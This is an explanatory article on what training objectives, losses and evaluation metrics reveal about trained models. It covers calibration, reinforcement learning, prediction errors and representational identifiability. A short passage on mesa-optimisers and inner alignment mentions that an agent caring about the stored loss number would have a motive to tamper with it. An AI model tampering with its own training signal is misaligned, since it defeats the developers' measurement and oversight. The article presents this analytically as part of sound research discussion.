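# What training objectives and evaluation metrics reveal about learned systems, and their limits

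## What are training objectives and evaluation metrics, and what do people infer from them?

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than hand-written rules. Its developers choose a quantity, called the training objective, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the system to lower that quantity (a loss) or raise it (a reward). They then test the system with an evaluation metric, which is a rule that turns the system's test outputs into a number and is not used in training.

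An objective or metric can usually be written in a line or two, while the trained system may consist of billions of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them. People therefore rely on the objective and the scores to infer what a system does, how it works inside and what, if anything, it pursues. These inferences range from nearly certain to little better than guesses.

### How training works in a small network

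A small network can learn to read handwritten digits. Each input is a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives the network 784 numbers. These feed into 30 intermediate units, which feed into ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Every unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and its own constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and this network has 23,860 of them. The ten outputs, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the network's probabilities for the ten digits. Before training, the parameters are random, so the network's answers are no better than chance.

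Training needs a measure of error. The usual choice for such a task is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct digit), summed over the n training images.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an image's correct digit, that image adds about 0.1 to the sum. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

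Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. For each parameter the computer calculates a slope: how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little way downhill:

new value = old value − η × slope,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of images, and the procedure goes through the whole training set many times. The programmer writes nothing about loops, strokes or any other part of a digit.

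Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward instead of a correct answer. The digit reader could learn this way. The program draws one digit at random according to the network's probabilities, and a grader returns 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. A grader is any program, person or model that assigns a reward or score. The update then makes rewarded answers more probable. A system's policy is its rule for choosing actions or outputs based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning is more typically used to train policies that control a robot or play a game, where the reward may arrive only after a long series of actions.

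### Why the objective and the metric often differ

Anyone who uses the digit reader cares about accuracy, the share of digits it gets right. Gradient descent cannot optimize accuracy directly, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes none of the answers, so the slope of accuracy is zero. Occasionally an answer flips and accuracy jumps, but a jump doesn't give the computer a usable direction either. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with every weight, so developers train on it and report accuracy.

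Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but not always, as the blog post *Miscellaneous Talk on Function Smoothing* points out. Suppose one network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 on each of three images. It gets all three right, with an average loss of 0.51. Another gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4, and puts the remaining 0.6 for the last image on a single wrong digit. Its average loss is lower, at 0.31, but it gets only two images right. Reinforcement learning can get around this problem by using the probability of sampling the right digit, which, unlike accuracy, changes smoothly with the parameters. The post considers this approach excessive for a plain classifier.

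A metric also differs from an objective in the data used to compute it. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with different writers for the two sets. Cross-entropy is an objective when computed on the training images but a metric when computed on the test images, because nothing in the network changes in response to the test result. However, developers often use scores on images held back from training to choose the learning rate or to choose between versions of a system, so a metric can influence which system people keep without directly changing its parameters.

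### How a language model acquires several objectives

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn the same way in several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is again cross-entropy, with the token that actually came next as the correct answer. The model is in effect a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token. Training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

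Post-training refines a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images or good answers to users' questions, usually with the same loss. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy whose actions are tokens. It has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's preferences between answers and usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to grade answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

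By the end, developers have trained the same parameters on at least three objectives, so "the training objective of a chatbot" no longer refers to a single objective. Saying that a chatbot only predicts the next token describes its pre-training correctly but leaves out its later training. The usual metrics differ from all of these objectives. Developers mostly report results on benchmarks. Each benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with an evaluation metric, such as the share of exam questions that the model answers correctly.

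### What people infer from them

There is a reasonable case for explaining a system by its objective. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students easily understand those lines. The millions of resulting weights can be inspected just as freely, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could use them to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. They attributed the difference to compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has reduced strong play at Go to a short list of rules, and a network that plays Go well has to store much of that complexity in its weights. They argued that the loss, the learning rule and the architecture are the parts people can understand, at least for now, and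 that knowing them is more useful than having only the weights to someone who wants to change the system. They left open the possibility that someone will find a compact description of a trained network.

Their argument concerns how a system came about. People who know the objective or the scores often draw conclusions about the finished system, and these conclusions need more support the further they go beyond what the objective or scores directly show.

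The safest inference from a training objective is about what training favours. Given the loss and the data, we can calculate which of two parameter settings has the lower loss, and training pushes towards lower loss almost by definition. Working out what particular losses favour is harder. Training can also fail to reach a low loss. In one textbook exercise with the digit reader, which used squared error as its loss, a learning rate of 3 led to about 95 per cent accuracy on the test images. With the same network, loss and data, a learning rate of 100 left accuracy at about 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

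People also infer from an objective or a score how the system will behave in new situations. If training has selected a system for low loss across a broad range of situations, low loss in other situations is a reasonable first guess. The guess gets weaker as the new cases move away from the training distribution, the range and frequency of examples on which the system trained. The score of 95 per cent is good evidence about digits from new writers, because the test included new writers, but it is no evidence about letters. Given a picture of the letter K, the network still divides its probability among the ten digits, and nobody could predict from the test score which digit will get the highest probability.

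The most ambitious inference goes from the objective or the score to the system's mechanism (the internal computation that turns its input into its output) or to a learned goal (an outcome that the system steers towards across varied situations). For example, a program can classify pictures of digits by measuring only how dark each picture is and choosing the digit whose average darkness is closest. It gets 2,225 of the 10,000 test images right, more than twice the rate of guessing. The program has no sense of shape, though someone who knew only its score might infer that it had a rough one. A score of 95 per cent rules out a mechanism this crude but leaves many others possible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways, one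 through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts.

### Three meanings of "optimises"

Loose use of the word "optimises" makes it seem easier than it is to infer a system's goal from its training objective. "The system optimises X" may mean only that training selected the system for X. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They say the same is generally true of image classifiers, which training selects for low error but which carry out no optimisation of their own.

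The phrase may instead mean that the system's behaviour scores well on X, whatever the cause. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a method that infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it) would recover. Even a brick has such an objective, namely a function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else. The digit reader optimises accuracy in this sense, although nobody trained it on accuracy.

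On the strongest reading, the system internally searches for X. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A car's route planner fits this definition because it compares possible routes by travel time and keeps the fastest. Training might also produce a neural network that runs this kind of search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion in its search a mesa-objective, as opposed to the base objective on which training selected the network. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, not one written by a programmer, so it can differ from the base objective outside training.

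Each reading needs different evidence. The training code and data show what training selected for. Tests show how well the behaviour scores on X, at least on the cases tested. Internal search is a property of the algorithm the network runs, and Hubinger and colleagues state explicitly that it is not a property of input–output behaviour. They add that once training ends, the system's output no longer depends on the base objective. When deployed, the digit reader computes ten probabilities but no loss. They acknowledge that one assumption in their account is unsettled, namely whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. A learned goal in the sense used above does not require explicit search.

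The meaning of "loss" can also shift. It can refer to the calculation that physically runs on a computer during training and changes the parameters, or to the mathematical function behind that calculation, which people prove theorems about. Both uses are clear enough, but confusion starts when people say that a loss "represents" a goal or is "aligned with" it, or that a system "wants" low loss.

Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as the match between the loss function and the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment as the match between the mesa-objective and the loss function. Some researchers find these definitions hard to make precise. For example, the claim that a loss is aligned with the goal of writing good novels could mean that the computer records a low loss only when the system has written a good novel. It could also mean that training on this loss produces a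 model that readily writes good novels when asked. The first claim is about measurement, the second predicts how a trained system will behave, and either could be true without the other. The phrase "the agent wants low loss" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent cares about the number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss, which would give it a motive to tamper with that number. It could also mean that the agent cares whether its predictions match the facts, in which case it would gain nothing by tampering.

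The critics would rather state what they want the system to compute and do, and why a given loss should bring that about. Defenders reply that it is still useful to name a problem before anyone has made it precise, and that one useful contrast survives the criticism. Training sometimes rewards behaviour the designers did not want, and sometimes rewards the right behaviour but still leaves the system with a different aim. This contrast is real, but it can be described in plain words without suggesting that a loss function contains a goal.

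### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Researchers start from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units take on while it processes a particular input.

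A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out whether the activations carry particular information, such as a word's part of speech. In ablation, researchers switch off part of a network and observe how its output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another to find which ones cause a difference in output. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, which helps because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

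These tools support claims of different strength. A probe might show that the digit reader's 30 intermediate units encode the slant of the handwriting, even if slant has no influence on the answers. To test for that influence, researchers would have to change the activity that encodes slant and see whether the answers change too. Such work is slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation that passes this test may still cover only part of what produces the behaviour.

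## What does a loss function tell us about the system it produces?

A loss function determines what a system would output if training lowered the loss as far as the data allow. Real training stops short of that point, but the ideal case is still the place to start because we can work it out completely with mathematics, and because different losses have different ideal outputs on the same data.

### What a perfect minimiser outputs

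Suppose a network predicts delivery times, and parcels with a certain description take 1, 2 or 9 days, each equally often. The description is the network's only input, so it has to give one prediction for all of them. Squared error is the square of the distance between prediction and outcome, and the prediction that minimizes its average is the mean, 4. The average squared error is then 12.7, against 16.7 for a prediction of 2. Absolute error is the distance itself, and the best prediction is the median, 2, with an average error of 2.7, against 3.3 for a prediction of 4. The nine-day parcels account for the difference. A prediction of 2 misses them by seven days, which becomes 49 when squared, so raising the prediction to 4 lowers the average squared error even though it increases the error on the faster parcels. Under absolute error, raising the prediction from 2 to 3 reduces the error on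 the nine-day parcels by one day but adds a day to the error on both the one-day and two-day parcels.

Two networks with the same architecture and data but different losses would therefore predict 4 days and 2 days, and each prediction would minimize its own loss. A customer who took 4 days as the typical delivery time would be wrong, since two in three parcels arrive within two days.

Cross-entropy applies when the prediction is a set of probabilities. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the model's, the average loss splits into two parts:

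cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are and does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p and equals minus the sum Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]. Because log z is at most z − 1, that sum is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the KL divergence is never negative. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere, so that is where the loss is lowest.

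For example, suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765 nats. The difference of 0.154 is the KL divergence, and the remaining 0.611 is the entropy, the lowest average loss any forecast can achieve. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so we cannot tell from a language model's loss alone how far the model is from the ideal.

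The same argument holds for every input separately. A language model that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would give each possible next token exactly the probability that it follows the preceding text in the training distribution. These probabilities describe text, and only indirectly the world. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the ideal model repeats it in the same proportion.

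### Calibration in pre-trained models

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out as predicted. A model that perfectly minimises cross-entropy is calibrated, but a model can also be calibrated when its cross-entropy is far above the minimum. In a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance every morning is calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet.

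Calibration is realistic to expect of actual models because it does not require them to be near the global minimum of the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. If we scale up or down together the probabilities of all outputs that the model rates above some threshold, the slope of the loss is equal in size to the gap between the total probability the model gives those outputs and their true share of the text. Any gap therefore creates a slope that gradient descent can follow to reduce the loss. The argument needs only that the model can represent this simple rescaling.

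In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this to whole answers. Their example is a model that is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its loss from 0.696 to 0.673, if we count only whether each answer is right or wrong. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pre-training leaves no such improvement that the model could easily learn.

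A model can easily learn to adjust its confidence in a whole answer only if it can work out from the question alone how likely it is to reach each answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens, so to lower its confidence in Paris, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. The researchers therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and that calibration could fail when a model reasons at length before answering.

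They tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments, on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50.

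Other measurements show much worse calibration. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across bins of answers grouped by confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an error above 0.3 for every base model it evaluated on mathematics benchmarks, mostly because the models were overconfident. The conflict may come from differences in how the two groups prompted the models and measured confidence. "Confidence" can mean the probability of a token, the share of samples that agree, or a percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The derivation from cross-entropy applies directly to the first, and to the second under the condition above, but it gives no reason to trust the third. Pre-training lowered the loss on written percentages, as on other text, by making them resemble what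 people write, regardless of how often the model itself is right.

Small errors also add up over a long text, because its total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences of the individual tokens. An average excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which means the model typically gives a human text of that length about 22,000 times less probability than it should. During generation, the model also has to continue its own output, so its earlier errors can lead to more. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of models' generated text with the models' loss on human text, which would be equal in an ideal model. Earlier work had found that the gap between the two grows as generations get longer, and that the text becomes more random and worse. In models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues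 found that the larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as the smaller ones. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains that, in the theoretical worst case, a small cross-entropy puts hardly any limit on what a model does over a long generation.

### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Suppose the loss is replaced with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose also that the right answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70 per cent of the time, and nothing in the question shows which cases those are. A policy that answers "yes" with probability q gets an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. That is 0.58 for the calibrated policy, with q = 0.7, and 0.70 for the policy that always answers "yes". Perfect training on this reward therefore puts all the probability on the most likely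 answer, so the optimal policy is not calibrated.

The evidence mostly fits. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and poorly calibrated afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the third, which developers had trained further with direct preference optimisation. That method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its objective has no calibrated optimum.

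In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded the model only for correctness and asked it to state its confidence. On new questions of the same kind, accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent and the expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

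The calibration error on familiar questions seems to have fallen because the model was right more often, not because its stated confidence became more informative. A model that always says it is certain has a calibration error equal to its rate of wrong answers. That would be 0.37 on the familiar questions, where accuracy was 63.0 per cent, and 0.46 on the other six sets, where it was 53.9 per cent. Both match the measured errors. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

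Damani and colleagues changed the optimum by subtracting the Brier score from the correctness reward. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Like cross-entropy, it is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. After training on this reward, accuracy on familiar questions was 62.1 per cent and the calibration error was 0.03. On the other six sets, the calibration error was 0.21.

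The choice of penalty affects which answers training favours. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, an answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores 0. Training would favour deliberate nonsense over an honest guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in practice: models trained with badly designed confidence rewards were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on the harder questions.

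A model trained with reinforcement learning can end up better or worse calibrated than its base. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared models on trivia questions. One model trained by reinforcement learning alone had a calibration error of 0.156, 0.042 above its base. Another, which had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.146 for its base. Rewarding correctness removes the reason to expect good calibration, and how well calibrated the model ends up depends on the rest of its training.

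### The case for explaining a system by its objective

A short formula thus predicts a measurable property of networks with billions of parameters, including some of the conditions under which the property breaks down. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that a network is easier to understand through its training than through its weights. They add that we should expect little from describing the weights directly, because most of what a trained network stores comes from the world. For example, knowledge of balloons includes the facts that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates this list, so no short description of the network can contain it. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns before asking how it works.

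Supporters of a related proposal in neuroscience argue that theoretical and experimental research on brains would benefit from focusing on the three components that designers of artificial networks specify: objective functions, learning rules and architectures.

Neither argument rests on the objective alone. Cross-entropy contains nothing about balloons, and a language model trained on cooking recipes has the same loss function as one trained on court judgments. The objective determines the form of the best answers, and the data supply their content. There is also a risk of explaining too much, because once a system's behaviour is known, it is easy to tell a story in which its training objective led to it. A better test is to predict something surprising from the objective and then look for it.

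### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They borrowed a method from the study of animals, based on the idea that the problem that shaped a system can suggest its strengths and weaknesses. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than related jays that depend less on buried food. McCoy and colleagues took the problem that shaped language models to be predicting the next word of Internet text with a neural network.

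They made three predictions, all about tasks with a single correct answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant:

- Models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity.
- Models will do worse when the correct output is an improbable piece of text.
- Models will do worse when the input is improbable, but this effect will be weaker than the effect of the output.

The first and third predictions follow largely from the network seeing fewer examples of rare things in training. The second rests on Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should determine the answer. If the network has learned the cipher slightly wrong, however, the first factor is above zero for some wrong messages too. Suppose it is 0.9 for the correct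 message and 0.01 for a wrong one, and the wrong message is a thousand times more common as a piece of text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, which makes the wrong message the more probable output. McCoy and colleagues claim that a model's errors will look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does so.

Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To produce very improbable text, the researchers took sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. A person decoding letter by letter would have no reason to show such a gap.

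The other two predictions also held up, though the effects were smaller. GPT-4 translated 42 per cent of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin and 23 per cent into a rare variant. When it encoded sentences with the 13-place shift, it got 21 per cent of probable inputs right and 11 per cent of improbable ones, while the input's probability had no significant effect on the older GPT-3.5. In one error, GPT-4 was given a message with a shift of 12 that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and it gave a fluent answer that had little to do with the coded letters, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

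These results support the method, with two qualifications. First, the prediction of a weakness depends on the direction in which training pushes the model and on the assumption that training is incomplete. It does not follow from the minimum of the loss, because a model that reached that minimum would get the cipher exactly right however common or rare the message was. Second, McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, because it takes up far more of training than the later stages, but both of the models they tested had also been through those stages.

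Reasoning models offered a way to check how much the later stages of training matter. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on an early version, o1-preview. It did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable outputs to 92 per cent for the most probable.

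The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had nearly vanished, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking for lists in reverse alphabetical order in which every word began with the same letter. Even when accuracy was almost equal, rare tasks could take more reasoning. o1-preview scored 100 per cent on acronyms made from the first letters of words, the common task, and 99.9 per cent on acronyms made from the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the latter. This pattern makes sense if both kinds of training shaped the model, though OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1.

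GPT-4 dates from 2023 and o1-preview from 2024, and newer systems have since overtaken both, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model decodes a cipher. The method does not depend on them. It predicts which of two cases will be harder for a model, but not whether the model can manage both.

### Why trained systems miss the minimum

If the errors come from incomplete minimisation, it matters why minimisation is incomplete. One reason is a shortage of data. The perfect minimiser matches the true distribution, but training offers only a sample from it. Kalai and colleagues work out what this means for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A birthday that appears in many documents is easy to learn. The hard part is estimating how many birthdays the model has never seen, and for this they adapt an estimate due to Alan Turing: the probability of meeting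 something new is about equal to the share of the sample made up of things that have appeared exactly once. Their theorem states, roughly, that

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A model could avoid such mistakes by always replying "I don't know", but its loss would be very high, because people rarely write this where a date belongs. We can therefore predict false statements directly from the objective. The bound applies to calibrated models, so later training can bring the error rate below it by teaching a model to abstain.

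Limited capacity is another reason. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". In both cases the model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it gets at least half of the endings wrong however much text it trains on. Modern models can face similar limits. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Its input arrives as tokens that group several letters together. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Some tasks remain infeasible at any capacity. A well encrypted text has only one correct decryption, but no feasible computation can recover it without the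 key.

Gradient descent may also fail to find the best setting that the architecture can represent. The digit reader with too high a learning rate was an extreme case of this.

### When a wrong network has the lower loss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found a case where a lower loss does not mean a better network. The task is simple enough that the correct solution is known exactly. The data are strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After the first b, the rest of the string is determined, so a network that has kept count can predict it exactly.

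They used a long short-term memory network, which carries a memory, here three numbers, from one symbol to the next. They built one by hand, in which one memory cell goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. This network gives exactly the right probabilities for strings of any length. They then trained networks of the same design in the usual way, in 3,360 runs that varied the amount of data, the starting weights and the standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the chance features of a sample along with its real pattern). They tested on every string with up to 1,500 a's and measured accuracy on the fully predictable part of each string.

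The hand-built network scored 100 per cent and the best trained network 77 per cent. The trained network had learned to count, but imperfectly. Its longest training string had 21 a's, and it handled every string up to 72 a's. At 73, it began to accept strings that were one b short.

Their losses on the training data were the same to three decimal places, 0.358. Another trained network, from a run without the usual precautions, scored only 65 per cent on the test, yet its training loss was 0.357, lower than that of the provably correct network.

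This can happen because of chance in the sample. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, as before, but it rained on 73 of the 100 days on record. The true forecast of 0.7 then has an average loss of 0.585 nats a day, while a forecast of 0.73 has an average loss of 0.583. The hand-built network gives the true probabilities, so a network that also fits chance variation in the sample can have a lower loss on that sample.

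More data would shrink this effect but not remove the underlying difficulty. The process that generated the strings added each further pair of letters with probability 0.7, so a string with 73 or more a's turns up about five times in a trillion. Getting all of them wrong adds almost nothing to a network's loss, even on unlimited data. The test gave every length equal weight, while the training loss weighted each by its frequency. A person who looks at the data sees a counting rule that ought to hold at any length, but following the rule at lengths that rarely occur barely reduces cross-entropy.

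Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss because they believe small weights make solutions simpler and more general. In this case the penalty made matters worse, because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to switch parts of its memory fully on or off. With a mild version of one common penalty, the lowest total loss near the hand-built network was about 250, compared with about 17 near the best trained network.

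Lan and colleagues had more success with minimum description length, which measures a network's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write it down. The objective adds this length to the cross-entropy. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so a whole number like 127 takes fewer bits than a finely tuned value like 0.387. On this measure, where lower is better, the hand-built network scored about 3,900 and the best trained one about 5,900. None of the networks they tried close to the hand-built one scored better than it did.

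They conclude that trained networks fail on such tasks because of the usual objectives, not because of bad luck in training. Their evidence covers one artificial language and one very small network, and they could examine only limited regions around the networks they had, so a network with a shorter description and worse behaviour might exist elsewhere. The new objective is also impractical for gradient descent, because a tiny change to a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, and the total then changes too abruptly to have a usable slope. The same problem keeps developers from training directly on accuracy.

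## Do two systems with the same loss work the same way inside?

Lan and colleagues' hand-built network and their best trained one had nearly the same training loss but behaved differently on long strings. A loss is an average, so systems with equal losses can still respond differently to particular inputs. For example, two digit classifiers that each misread 5 per cent of the test images may misread different ones. The case that two systems work alike inside is strongest when they give identical outputs for every input, so we start there and then consider systems whose outputs match less closely.

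### When identical outputs imply equivalent representations

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. In language models and many classifiers, the last representation of an input x is a list of m numbers, f(x). The network also has a list of m numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. It scores each output by the dot product f(x)·g(y), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

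p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

Two networks can give the same probabilities with different numbers inside. If we double the first entry of every f(x) and halve the first entry of every g(y), no dot product changes. More generally, we can apply any invertible linear map (a reversible combination of stretching, rotating and shearing) to f if we apply the compensating map to g. Identical outputs can therefore show at most that two networks' representations match up to such a map.

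Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that identical outputs do establish this for a large family of models. The result needs a diversity condition: the vectors f(x) must span all m dimensions, and so must the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between the output vectors and the vector of one fixed output y₀. If one model meets the condition and a second model gives the same p(y|x) for every x and y, then

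f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x,

where f′ is the second model's representation and A is a single invertible matrix.

The proof takes a few lines. Subtracting the log-probability of y₀ from that of y cancels the sum in the denominator:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)].

If the two models assign the same probabilities, the right-hand sides of their equations are equal. We then choose m outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent and write one equation for each. Solving these m equations gives the m entries of f(x) as linear functions of f′(x), with the same coefficients for every input.

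Language models easily meet the diversity condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, while its representations have on the order of thousands of dimensions.

For interpretability, the theorem implies that if a linear probe can read some property of the input from one model's last representation, a linear probe can read it equally well from the other's. Distances between representations may differ between the two models, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. The theorem covers only the last representation. The two networks may have different architectures and compute f(x) by different steps. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem.

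Two networks may learn representations that agree with each other without recovering the variables that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes Roeder and colleagues' result, which relates two learned representations, from the stronger claim that a learned representation recovers those variables.

### What a next-token predictor has to track

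The theorem leaves open what the shared representation contains. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, derived a prediction about this from the theory of optimal prediction. They used sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict optimally by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating it by Bayes' rule after every token. These probabilities form the observer's belief state.

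One example is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 1 then 0 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next token is therefore a 1 with probability one half after either pair, but the token after that is certain to be a 0 in the first case and is a 1 with probability three quarters in the second. A predictor that merged these two belief states about the position in the pattern would predict the next token equally well but the following one less well.

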